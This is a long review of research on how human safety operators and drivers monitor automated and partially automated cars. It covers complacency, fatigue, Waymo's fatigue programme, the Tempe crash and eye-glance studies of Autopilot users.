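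On a fixed route, operators of a better system see fewer failures almost by definition. But a company that improves its software usually moves on to harder streets, and an update can introduce new faults, so the number of failures an operator sees in a week may not fall.

The argument also depends on people missing a larger share of failures when failures are rarer. Vigilance research supports this, and the NTSB cites a 1982 review that agrees. Parasuraman and colleagues found no such difference between 56 and 87.5 percent reliability, but that range is narrow, and even their more reliable automation left a failure to the human every five minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could still be a problem at 99 percent reliability or above. Testing this at the failure rates of a mature fleet is hardly practical. At one failure every 400 hours, observing 100 failures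 would take 40,000 hours of watching. Planting artificial failures would be quicker, but it would make failures more common and so change the behaviour under study.

According to a slide presentation hosted by NASA, automating more of a job brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. Showing people what the system is doing can reduce those problems, according to the same presentation. If so, the decline in monitoring depends partly on how the system is designed.

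The last premise is that the share of failures operators miss must rise faster than the failure rate falls. The rate of missed failures is the failure rate multiplied by the chance of missing one. Suppose a system improves from one failure per 100 miles to one per 10,000, and the operator's chance of missing a failure rises from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. Failures become 100 times rarer, but the operator becomes 50 times as likely to miss each one, so missed failures per mile only halve. The table shows this case and some variations, all with assumed numbers.

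| Failure rate | Chance of missing a failure | Missed failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 5% | 5 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 10% | 10 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 20% | 20 |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 100% | 1 |

The hundredfold improvement breaks even when the operator misses one failure in ten. Templeton calculated the same break-even point for a tenfold improvement, with an operator who initially missed one moment in 100.

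The damage is limited, however, because an operator can at most miss every failure. An operator who starts by missing one failure in 1,000 can become at most 1,000 times worse. Once the software has improved by more than that, to less than one failure per 100,000 miles, fewer failures get through than at the start, even if the operator is asleep. The limit is much lower for a poor monitor. The best group in Greenlee's larger experiment missed about 12 percent of hazards in the first ten minutes. An operator who starts at that level can get only about eight times worse, so if the software improves by more than that, fewer failures get through. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a fleet whose operators were very good to begin with.

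A better system could still be more dangerous overall. The failures that remain after years of development may be the ones that leave the operator least time to act. Companies also tend to test more as their software improves, and a fleet that halves its missed failures per mile but drives ten times as far has five times as many missed failures in total.

### Complacency or choice in Tempe

The Tempe crash is hard to attribute to complacency because the operator looked away for such long periods. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look on the first lap a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", which suggests that she chose to look away. Yet it also described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which suggests a predictable result of working with reliable machines.

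Several facts suggest that the operator chose to look away from the road. A phone was by the console before the drive began, and *The Voice* was already streaming when the car reached public roads, so she had set up both before the car's driving that night could have given her any reason to trust it. The defence says she was reading work messages, but that would also have been a choice. People look at phones while driving ordinary cars too, so the behaviour can be explained without automation.

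On the other reading, she chose to look down, and complacency explains why the choice seemed acceptable. She had already made about 70 trips on the route, and if the car had needed little help on them, she had good reason to think that nothing would happen while she looked down. *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures* suggests that drivers may take up other activities out of boredom, complacency or high trust in the system. Trust can also make those activities seem safe.

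The two readings are compatible, so calling the behaviour "deliberate" does not rule out complacency, but the phone use does not prove it either. Under the behavioural definition, any operator who checks too little could count as complacent, including one who would have ignored the road in any car. Complacency explains the lapse only if the operator would have watched more closely had the system seemed less reliable. The NTSB supported its finding with research on other people and machines, which makes complacency a plausible explanation for Vasquez's behaviour but does not prove it.

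The researchers Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Aerossurance's *Complacency* reproduces the passage. The NTSB cites the same work in its account of complacency, but it also criticised Uber for not recognising and guarding against the risk.

Vasquez's own behavior could show whether she looked away because of complacency or because she simply disregarded the rules. If complacency was the cause, she should have looked away for longer or more often as uneventful trips accumulated over her months on the job. She should also have looked away less often when she was driving manually, and less often for a while after the car made a mistake. If she simply disregarded the rules, she should have looked away often from her first solo shifts, and about as much in either mode. On the crash trip, her 26.5-second look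 came about four and a half minutes before the car's only takeover alert, and every later look was shorter. This is weak evidence for complacency, because she still looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and a single routine alert is a poor test. Cabin video from her earlier shifts would be a much better test, but her supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed such footage.

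## Fatigue and sleepiness on monitoring shifts

An operator who checks the car constantly and never touches a phone can still become too tired to notice a hazard. Sleepiness, the pressure to fall asleep, builds up with lost sleep and long hours awake. It also follows the body clock, which makes most people sleepiest in the early hours of the morning. Active fatigue comes from effort, such as a day spent supervising a test car that drives poorly in heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monotony and too little to do, and it can affect someone who slept well the night before. A nap helps a sleepy operator but doesn't remove the monotony that causes passive fatigue.

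Automation brings on passive fatigue by removing the constant small corrections to speed and steering that keep drivers busy, so the operator of a test car mostly watches. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) used this effect to study fatigue without depriving anyone of sleep. Its 20 participants sat in a Ford simulator with Level 3 automation and no other task. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers expected signs of fatigue within as little as 15 minutes. The sessions took place in the afternoon, when the body clock also makes many people drowsy, so monotony may not have been the only cause of fatigue. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports a similar effect from recordings of brain activity on a test track. Unlike Level 3 drivers, safety operators have to keep scanning the road,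 which gives them more to do but also rules out most of the pastimes that relieve boredom.

Sleepiness shows most clearly in the eyes. Blinks get longer, the eyelids droop, and eventually the eyes close for seconds at a time. A sleepy driver in an ordinary car also drifts within the lane and corrects too sharply, but that sign disappears when the car steers itself. On reaction tests, sleepy people respond more slowly and sometimes miss a signal. Active fatigue can also slow reactions, even in someone who is in no danger of falling asleep. Passive fatigue may look like sleepiness or like boredom. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) filmed people in an automated car on a monotonous test track for *Small Talk, Big Impact?* and saw yawns and slow blinks, but also finger-twirling, whistling and self-talk. Because the signs overlap, a company cannot use a camera that detects long blinks to determine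 whether an operator needs more sleep or a busier route.

### Shuttle operators in Linköping

There are few studies of people who monitor automated vehicles for a living. One is *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025), which covered all eight operators of three small automated shuttles in Linköping, Sweden. The operators were professional bus drivers with four days of extra training. The shuttles serve a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a nearby suburb at about 13 km/h (8 mph). The operator on board watches the road, takes over when necessary and looks after the passengers.

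In May 2021, the researchers followed each operator through the first and last hours of monitoring on one afternoon shift. Electrodes recorded blinks and heartbeat, and eye-tracking glasses recorded gaze. Every five minutes, the operators rated themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). At 7, a person feels sleepy but can stay awake without effort.

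The operators' sleepiness ratings rose by about one point in 50 minutes. Over the same period, their heart rate fell by about four beats a minute and their blinks became slightly longer, both typical of growing sleepiness. Nobody gave a rating above 7. The operators took a break between the first and last hours, and their ratings were not significantly higher in the last hour, although their blinks were a little longer. This pattern suggests passive fatigue that builds up during a drive and mostly lifts during a break, rather than tiredness that accumulates over the shift. However, with only eight people, the study could easily have missed a modest build-up.

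A second study covered two months of ordinary work in 2023. Operators wore activity trackers and rated their sleepiness before and after each shift. According to the trackers, they had slept for less than six hours before 27 percent of shifts, yet only about 1 percent of their ratings reached 7. Ahlström and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy, since other research suggests that people judge their own sleepiness well. Part of the reason may be that operators rated themselves when they were not monitoring, so drowsiness in the middle of a drive could have passed by the end of the shift. A mathematical model based on sleep, time of day and time on task estimated that sleepiness peaked above 7 in about 4 percent of shifts, which is still rare but more common than the operators' ratings indicated.

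The gaze recordings were more worrying. For six places on the route, the researchers decided in advance where an operator needed to look, for example to both sides before a junction. Operators failed to look left in 21 percent of the cases where they should have, right in 38 percent and behind in 58 percent. They looked at a phone 3 percent of the time overall and about 10 percent of the time at one bus stop. Some may have checked the sides with peripheral vision, which the eye-tracking glasses could not detect.

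Operators divided their glances in almost the same way in the first and last hours of their shifts, so tiredness from the work probably doesn't explain the missed looks. Habit or trust in the shuttle seems more likely, since most operators had worked at the site for over a year. Better rest would probably not have corrected these habits.

Ahlström and colleagues describe their results as a best case. The employer chose the operators for their good health and dedication, gave them time to recover between shifts and let them take short breaks as needed. The operators also spent 40 percent of their working days driving ordinary buses or trams. A lone operator repeating a loop late at night, as in Tempe, works in much less favourable conditions.

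### Safety drivers' own accounts

Interviews with people who test cars on city streets suggest that the job is more strenuous. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) spoke to 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. Twenty-four said they had to pay much more attention when supervising than when driving by hand. Few said their attention declined, even over long periods, and some said it increased. One described the work as "very brain-intensive" and said it left him very tired at the end of the day, which sounds like active fatigue.

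Several features of the job could explain why the drivers felt busy rather than bored. City streets are varied and unpredictable, and the drivers usually supervised for no more than an hour at a time, with regular breaks. The software also kept changing, and engineers gave the drivers only a rough idea of what was new in each version, so they had to find the new faults on the road. One driver recalled an update with so many strange problems that the crew felt very unsafe and had to watch closely.

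The drivers had limited trust in the cars. Some had been afraid at first and became more comfortable within days, but one said it took about a year to get to know the car properly. In a risky situation, 21 of the 26 preferred to take control, even if the automated system might be making the right decision. This wariness protects against complacency but makes it harder to relax on a long shift. Worry about the consequences of a crash added to the strain. Eight drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident, and another prayed every morning to come home safely. The drivers coped partly by swapping guesses and solutions with colleagues. They said they learned a car's limits better from frightening moments than from lessons.

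Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may have been unwilling to admit to lapses, but fear of an employer cannot explain the whole result. Nine of the 26 drivers had already left their jobs, and only two of the 26 did not report paying much more attention, so at least seven of those nine did report it. The drivers may also have misjudged their own attention. The Linköping operators rated themselves as alert but missed many of the glances their route required. Nobody tracked the eyes of the drivers in China, so their accounts are better evidence of how hard the work feels than of how well they watch.

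The kind of fatigue an operator feels may change as the software improves. One driver said she often finished the day in a bad mood when she worked with a car that braked abruptly, and felt much better after moving to a company whose cars drove smoothly. A smoother car takes less effort to supervise, so active fatigue should ease. But on a quiet route it also leaves the operator with less to do, and passive fatigue may develop instead.

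### Waymo's fatigue programme

Early in the self-driving car project that became Waymo, Google told volunteer test drivers to pay attention, but they often became distracted or showed signs of fatigue, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022). Google concluded that the safest course was to build a car that never needed a person to take over. Axios gives no figures for the trial, and the story supports the strategy Waymo later followed, but the result is consistent with later experiments on monitoring.

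Waymo, which still needed operators for testing, said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it had a fatigue management programme for them. *Waymo's fatigue risk management framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) proposed a fuller system for preventing, monitoring and reducing fatigue during Level 4 road tests. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes the system's five parts in some detail.

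The first part is continued education, which teaches operators to prevent fatigue through self-care and good habits, recognise its signs and respond to them. This is probably the cheapest measure and the hardest to test by itself, because its effect depends on whether operators act on what they learn.

The second is awareness and reporting. Operators use their own devices to rate how alert or tired they feel in a Periodic Fatigue Survey. A supervisor can respond by giving them a break or physical activity. Waymo says employers should not use the survey to measure performance. Self-reports are useful only if operators can admit to being tired without risking their jobs. Freethink's *On the road to autonomous cars, driver fatigue will be a problem* notes that the framework includes voluntary and mandatory reporting.

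The third part, real-time assessment, does not depend on the operator's honesty. A driver monitoring system checks for signs of fatigue and can alert the operator with a tone, a vibration under the seat and a flashing light. It can also send live video to a person elsewhere, who judges the operator's condition. This human check should help with the signs of passive fatigue, which are ambiguous and may be hard to interpret with software.

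The fourth part, which Waymo calls supplemental engagement, gives the operator small tasks during monotonous stretches, such as answering a question about the weather or road conditions by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The tasks are meant to keep the operator alert, and according to Axios they also test motor and cognitive skills, so a slow or missing response could reveal fatigue before the operator's eyelids droop. This part also includes a second alert when control passes from the system to the human, to guard against a tired operator switching to manual driving by accident.

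The last part is adaptive scheduling, in which Waymo plans shifts, breaks and days off to limit fatigue, and gives other work to operators who are too tired to drive safely. Ahlström and colleagues cite a study that supports this approach, in which London bus drivers who had less than 11 hours off between shifts, or who worked six or more days without a rest day, were more likely to be sleepy at work. This is a correlation from a different job, but bus drivers and safety operators have the same body clock and need for sleep.

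Waymo says its analysis of more than ten years of road operations showed that prevention and monitoring were not enough without active measures. Neither CleanTechnica nor Axios reports figures showing how much any of the five parts reduced fatigue or missed hazards. The evidence for the whole framework is therefore Waymo's experience and research on the separate components. Waymo could test the framework more directly by comparing drowsiness alerts per 1,000 hours before and after it introduced the button tasks. Ahlström and colleagues argue that no technical quick fix can make operators vigilant and that the full range of measures is necessary. They studied an employer that managed fatigue well but did not compare it with one that managed it badly.

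### Asleep at the wheel

Public evidence of operators falling asleep is scarce. In November 2025, a passenger in San Francisco posted a video of a Tesla ride-hailing driver who appeared to be asleep until an alert from the car woke him. The passenger said the driver fell asleep at least three times during the trip and the beeping woke him each time, according to Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi ‘safety driver’ caught sleeping on video*. Carscoops reports that another rider claimed to have had the same driver and said he dozed throughout an hour-long trip from Temescal to San Francisco.

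The video is good evidence that the driver nodded off, but the number of times comes only from the passenger, and the second rider's story is an unverified online comment. The passenger reported the driver to Tesla through its app and said that Tesla had not replied after more than a week. Electrek's article includes no response from Tesla or any regulator.

The man was not testing a driverless prototype under California's autonomous vehicle rules. Tesla (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that all its rides in the state have a safety driver in the driver's seat using a Level 2 system. Electrek (2026) later reported that the commission classes the business as a chauffeur service, which exempts Tesla from the safety reporting required of companies such as Waymo and Zoox. His work was still very close to a safety operator's, since he was paid to supervise an automated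 car for hours at a time.

If the passenger's account is right, the alerts woke the driver but did not keep the driver from falling asleep again. Electrek argues that the system should have warned the driver sooner, especially by the third time. A company that received live video, as in Waymo's framework, could have ended the shift after the first alert.

Private drivers fall asleep in automated cars too. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old from Sacramento hit a highway patrol car and told authorities he had fallen asleep while his Tesla was in self-driving mode. Neither case shows how often operators fall asleep. A passenger filmed the San Francisco driver, but when an operator falls asleep alone in a test car, the only record may be on the employer's camera.

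### Conversation as a countermeasure

To see whether conversation could keep people alert despite passive fatigue, Cockram and colleagues recently tested a voice assistant called Zoe, built on an OpenAI language model, with 40 people in a Level 3 prototype on a closed rural track in Australia. Participants watched videos for about 35 minutes while the car drove, then sat with nothing to do for seven identical three-minute laps. On the sixth lap, Zoe talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 continued in silence.

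Both groups began with an average rating of about 3.1 on the Karolinska scale. Just before the conversation, the average was 4.5 in the group that would talk to Zoe and 4.1 in the other. Afterwards it fell to 3.4 in the first group but rose to 4.7 in the second. These changes differed by about 1.7 points, which was statistically significant and more than the Linköping operators' ratings rose in an hour of monitoring.

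The benefit may be short-lived, because participants gave their final rating within minutes of the conversation. The experiment compared talking to Zoe with silence, so a phone call or a chat with a colleague might work just as well as a language model. Cockram and colleagues mention an earlier simulator study in which a trivia game and a human co-driver both delayed signs of fatigue. In the test-track experiment, some participants still yawned and blinked slowly after talking to Zoe, and a few participants thought such an assistant could be distracting.

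Feeling more awake is useful only if it helps people respond to hazards. The experiment ended with a takeover request, but Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how well participants responded. They cite one encouraging simulator result, in which drivers who heard a simpler voice assistant every few minutes were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully. But those drivers were responding to a request, while a safety operator has to notice failures that trigger no alert. A conversation at the wrong moment could make that harder.

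A fleet could reduce this risk by using such an assistant only on quiet stretches and stopping it when traffic builds up. Zoe already had instructions to pause if the driver seemed busy and to stop if the conversation became a distraction. AVSC's limits on cabin conversation would also restrict the content. An operator could answer Zoe's questions about the road ahead but not play the word games that some participants asked for.

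## Where drivers look when Autopilot-style systems are on

Most of the evidence on where people look while supervising a car in traffic comes from private drivers of partially automated cars, because researchers have filmed many more of them than safety operators. In a naturalistic study, cameras record drivers and the road ahead on ordinary trips, without staged hazards or instructions about when to look away. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has been collecting such footage from Tesla drivers since 2016, and several of the studies below use it.

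### Measuring a glance

A glance starts when the eyes reach a target, such as the centre screen, and ends when they move to another. Human coders can label glances from video, or an eye tracker can classify them. Researchers compare driving with the automation on and off. They usually measure how much of the time the driver looks off the road, how long each off-road glance lasts, and what share of those glances last longer than two seconds.

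Long glances should be counted separately because they are disproportionately risky. If a hazard is equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance that it appears during a glance is proportional to the glance's length, and the driver then takes, on average, half that length to look up. The expected delay therefore grows with the square of the length. One four-second glance adds as much expected delay as 16 one-second glances, even though the short ones take four times as long in total.

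The two-second threshold comes from guidelines for touchscreens and other devices in ordinary cars. According to *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026), both the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an industry group, limit a driver's average glance during a task to two seconds. NHTSA also has a test for long glances, quoted in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2020). The test requires that, for at least 21 of 24 participants, no more than 15 percent of each person's off-road glances exceed two seconds.

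The threshold comes from crash research. In the 100-Car Study, Virginia Tech researchers filmed drivers for about a year and found that looking away for a total of more than two seconds in a period of about six seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Because this finding concerns total time, it does not show when a single glance becomes dangerous. The drivers in the study were also steering, whereas a car with partial automation normally keeps its lane while the driver looks at a screen for three seconds. That makes the look safer as long as the system works, but if the system fails in that time, the driver has to recognise the failure as well as the hazard.

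### MIT's recordings of Autopilot drivers

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model of where drivers looked before and after 290 disengagements on highways. Drivers initiated all of the disengagements, and none was critical. Drivers looked at the road less before switching Autopilot off than afterwards.

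With Autopilot on, drivers took longer off-road glances and checked driving-related places, such as the mirrors and side windows, less often. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances went downwards or to the centre stack, the part of the dashboard that holds the touchscreen. ScienceAlert reports that 22 percent of these glances exceeded two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 percent in manual driving.

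The cameras recorded where drivers looked but not why. Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds* quotes the researchers as saying that the downward and centre-stack glances "were presumably non-driving related". Some of these glances may have been at the navigation map, but that would not explain why so many more were long with Autopilot on.

The MIT team found that drivers did not make up for long looks away with longer looks ahead. Their on-road glances lasted about as long in both modes. The length of these glances matters because a driver who looks up needs time to work out what the traffic is doing. Researchers who tested the in-car voice assistant treated six seconds of looking ahead as enough.

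The team analysed the glances with a Bayesian mixed model, which accounts for the similarity between glances by the same driver. Because of that similarity, 290 disengagements by a small group are weaker evidence than 290 by different people. The model estimates a typical pattern for the group and each driver's departure from it. If there is little footage of a driver, the model pulls that driver's estimate towards the group's.

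The Bayesian analysis starts with a wide range of possible values for quantities such as the typical glance length, then gives more weight to the values that fit the recordings better. The result is a range of plausible values with probabilities attached, which shows how uncertain each estimate is. The MIT team modelled both how long each glance lasts and where the eyes go next, so the model can generate realistic sequences of glances. Engineers can use these in crash simulations or to set targets for driver-monitoring systems. The model describes how glances change with Autopilot, but not what causes the change.

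*Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic from when they switched Autopilot on until they switched it off. Glances downwards and to the centre stack rose above 18 percent immediately after Autopilot came on, and hands-free driving increased by 32 percent. Drivers continued both behaviours until they were about to take over again.

The change in where drivers looked happened too quickly to be a vigilance decrement or passive fatigue, both of which take minutes to develop. The drivers seem to have already had a habit of looking away more when the car was steering, perhaps because they had learned to trust it on earlier trips. If safety operators have the same habit, shorter shifts will not correct it.

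### Other cars and other drivers

Studies that did not depend on disengagements had similar results. For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) lent a Tesla Model S to ten people for a week of commuting on a busy interstate. The drivers spent 74 percent of their glance time looking at the road ahead and 13 percent looking at the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances away from the road were longer, as was the maximum time they spent looking away in one cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take unusually long looks away, which is a different problem from making every look slightly longer.

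Recordings of touchscreen use in everyday driving also show longer glances. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) found that the average glance at the screen was 20 percent longer with adaptive cruise control and lane centring than in manual driving. On straight roads at up to 50 km/h (31 mph), the increase was 17 percent. Above 100 km/h (62 mph), glances were 47 percent longer with both systems on than with adaptive cruise control alone, so not having to steer seems to matter as well as not having to use the pedals.

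Drivers also take account of risk. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) tests a computer model against recordings of drivers from 2022 and 2023. In those recordings, glances inside the car became shorter as speed rose and longer when lane centring was on. Drivers may therefore be adjusting to what they believe the car can handle, which is reasonable if the belief is right.

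In the survey *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79 percent of respondents said they always monitored the road when driving manually, compared with 62 percent when using partial automation. People may overstate how attentive they are in both modes, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

### Evidence that drivers watch well enough

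*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), an earlier MIT study, reached a much more reassuring conclusion from the same programme of recordings. It examined whether drivers responded in time when it mattered, rather than how long they looked away. Its measure, "functional vigilance", combines a driver's ability to detect critical signals with the ability to judge when to supervise and when to drive.

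Annotators reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", challenging moments that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people annotated each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged the driver functionally vigilant in every case. According to *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, 90.6 percent of the responses were anticipatory, meaning the driver acted before the problem developed. Another 4.5 percent were rapid or timely, and the rest were classed as "other".

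The true rate of late responses could be above zero even though none occurred in 8,729 cases. If the cases were independent and representative, the statistical "rule of three" would put the rate below about one in 2,900 with 95 percent confidence, which would be an excellent record for a human monitor.

But the cases were not representative, because the researchers started from disengagements. If a driver looking at a phone missed a hazard that then passed harmlessly, there might have been no disengagement and so no case to review. California's disengagement reports have the same limitation. The finding is good evidence that drivers who took over usually did so in time, but much weaker evidence about how often drivers failed to take over when they should have.

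The system's frequent difficulties also probably helped keep drivers alert. According to Rei's summary, drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 percent) with Autopilot on. That works out to one tricky situation roughly every 13 Autopilot miles, the same interval Templeton cites between interventions in Uber's test cars. The researchers likewise suggested that drivers had learned the system's limits and that trouble was common enough to prevent excessive trust. Most of the miles came from older versions of Autopilot, so the result may not hold for a car that goes thousands of miles without a problem.

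*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) provides more independent support. Thirty commuters who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks. Once a week they had to leave the automation off, so the researchers could compare automated and manual driving by the same people on the same commute. Without this requirement, drivers might have used automation mainly on easy stretches, making it hard to separate the effect of the system from that of the road.

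The commuters used the automation for more than 70 percent of their interstate driving and tended to drive manually in demanding conditions. They showed no significant increase in fidgeting or signs of fatigue compared with the control days. Cooper and colleagues also concluded that the patterns of texting and radio listening they observed challenge the assumption that automation leads to dangerous distraction. However, they recorded what drivers were doing, not how long each glance lasted, so a driver who sent the same number of texts but looked at the phone for longer each time could appear unchanged.

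### The Chalmers reference model

The most detailed evidence that drivers' glances change little when assistance is on comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Ten Volvo V60 cars with eye trackers recorded everyday driving, mostly in Gothenburg, from December 2014 to September 2015. The assistance systems were adaptive cruise control and a lane keeping aid. The researchers wanted a reference model, a set of measures and normal values that engineers could compare a driver's behaviour with.

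Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019) concluded in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* that drivers' glances depended closely on the automation, the light and whether they were following another vehicle. In daylight with no vehicle ahead, drivers typically had their eyes on the road 85 percent of the time when driving manually and 79 percent with assistance.

The 2020 model concerned visual time-sharing, in which a driver repeatedly looks back and forth between the road and something else. The software counted a sequence only if it contained at least three off-road glances, with no look at the road between them lasting more than three seconds. It found 1,770 such sequences from 16 drivers, all in daylight on open, straight roads at more than 60 km/h (37 mph).

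Within these sequences, assistance made little difference to the length of off-road glances, with a median of 0.83 seconds in manual driving and 0.85 seconds with assistance. The model's estimated probability that the assisted median was truly longer was about 70 percent, so the data lean towards an effect but are also compatible with no effect.

A small change in the typical glance can noticeably change the share of long ones. The model treats glance lengths as log-normal, with many short glances and a long tail of rare, lengthy ones. If *m* is the median and *s* the spread, the share of glances over two seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(2/*m*)/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the reported spreads of 0.50 in manual driving and 0.52 with assistance, the shares are about 3.9 percent and 5.0 percent. The median was about 2 percent higher with assistance, but the share of long glances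 was more than a quarter higher. Under the model, the probability of a real increase in long glances was about 81 percent. Both shares are far below NHTSA's 15 percent guideline.

### Why the results differ

The studies are harder to reconcile if one reads only their conclusions than if one looks at what each measured.

| Source | Measure | Manual | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morando and colleagues, MIT, 2021 | Downward and centre-stack glances over 2 seconds | 4% | 22% |
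| Morando and colleagues, Chalmers, 2019 | Time with eyes on the road in routine driving | 85% | 79% |
| Morando and colleagues, Chalmers, 2020 | Time with eyes on the road during time-sharing | 49% | 48% |

Much of the disagreement among the three studies comes from the definition of time-sharing. The 2020 Chalmers study selected moments when drivers were already looking back and forth, so it could detect whether assistance changed how they did this, but not whether it made them do it more often. If a driver starts reading messages twice as often but in the same way, the glances within each sequence look the same. The routine-driving comparison includes the time between sequences, and there the effect of automation reappeared. The disagreement probably does not come from rival schools of researchers, since Alberto Morando was the lead author of all three studies.

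The Chalmers eye tracker recorded only whether the eyes were on or off the road ahead, so a mirror check and a look at a phone counted equally. MIT researchers separated the targets and found that mirror and side-window glances became less frequent while glances at the screen became longer. A combined measure would partly hide this shift, because the drop in short, useful glances would offset some of the added time spent on long, less useful ones.

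The studies also differed in their cars and drivers. A lane keeping aid generally steers less continuously than Autopilot, so Volvo drivers may have had more reason to keep watching. Only two of the 16 drivers in the Chalmers time-sharing study were in both the manual and assisted groups, so differences between people could have hidden or exaggerated an effect. The MIT studies compared the same people seconds apart, which removes that problem but makes the results depend on what happens around a disengagement.

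The recordings are fairly strong evidence that drivers look away more when a capable system is steering, and that long glances at screens account for much of the change. The size of the effect is less certain. The increase from 4 to 22 percent applies to one kind of glance, by Tesla owners, around the time they switched Autopilot off, so it is a poor estimate for partial automation in general.

### From longer glances to danger

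A long glance away from the road does no harm if nothing happens during it, and the MIT results make it likely that drivers choose when to look away. If the drivers had looked away at random for, say, a third of the time, they would have been looking elsewhere at the start of about 2,900 of the 8,729 tricky situations. Even allowing for short glances, one would expect some late responses, but the annotators found none. The drivers had probably put the phone down or looked up from the screen before the road became difficult.

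In a comment under Rei's post, a driver from the study wrote that they had learned Autopilot did badly when coming over the crest of a rise, and that on highways they watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits. Such knowledge helps only with dangers a driver can foresee. It offers less protection against a silent failure on a road that looks easy, which is the case that matters most for a safety operator. The Tempe operator's longest look away came on the same section of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

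Glance data can also make drivers look more attentive than they are. A person may stare at the road while thinking about something else. Participants in Greenlee's simulator experiments missed more hazards as time went on, although they had no phone to look at. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises research showing that drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems spread their gaze more widely, attend less to the centre of the road and make fewer glances at safety-critical areas. Some of their glances may land elsewhere on the windscreen, where a simple count would include them as eyes on the road.

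The choice of drivers is another problem. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* objects that MIT recruited owners through flyers, forums, social networks and word of mouth. Tesla enthusiasts, some of them shareholders, might drive especially carefully in a study that could vindicate the technology. MIT also used its own cars for short-term participants. It screened these participants' criminal and driving records and gave them more thorough training than an ordinary buyer gets. The researchers acknowledged that their sample was unusually "tech savvy" and lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers.

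This objection weakens the 2019 study more than the later glance studies. Careful volunteers who know about the cameras may respond better than other drivers, so the 2019 results may not hold for everyone. The later studies found that even such volunteers took long looks at a screen, and ordinary owners probably do so at least as much. The cameras may not have had much influence, though. The driver who commented on Slashdot reported remembering them and paying extra attention perhaps 1 percent of the time.

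A disengagement is also an unusual moment to study. People often switch the system off because they are about to do something, such as leave the highway. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars. After they removed turns, lane changes, stops at lights and signs, and unclear cases, 6,206 (38 percent) remained. In about two-thirds of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged.

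The last seconds with Autopilot on therefore include drivers already preparing to take over, who may look at the road more than they did a minute earlier. If so, the MIT model understates how much drivers look away in ordinary Autopilot use. The manual driving just afterwards is also a doubtful baseline, because a driver who has just taken over may watch the road more carefully than usual, or may look away more to check the mirrors before changing lanes. The comparison is good evidence that behaviour changes with the mode, but safety calculations should not apply the size of that change to a whole trip.

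### Newer systems and crash records

Recent field data show more about what drivers do with the controls than about where they look. Wang and Zhou's collection of takeover clips, published in November 2026, covers 99 vehicle models in city and higher-speed driving. About two-thirds of the takeovers involve factory-fitted systems, and the rest involve openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars. The video in each clip faces the road, so it cannot show whether the driver was watching the road before taking over.

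Newer cars also respond to inattention, which changes what a glance study measures. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) found that 14 first-time Autopilot users learned over a month to fit other activities between the car's attention reminders. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a similar trend among drivers of a Volvo, who were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month. Glances recorded in a driver's first week may therefore be a poor guide to later behaviour.

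Public comparisons of crash records are too crude to settle whether longer glances are dangerous. Tesla used its quarterly safety reports to claim that its cars with Autopilot engaged were close to ten times less likely to have an accident than the average car. But Electrek pointed out in 2021 that drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, while the figure for the average car included city streets and undivided roads, where accidents are more common.

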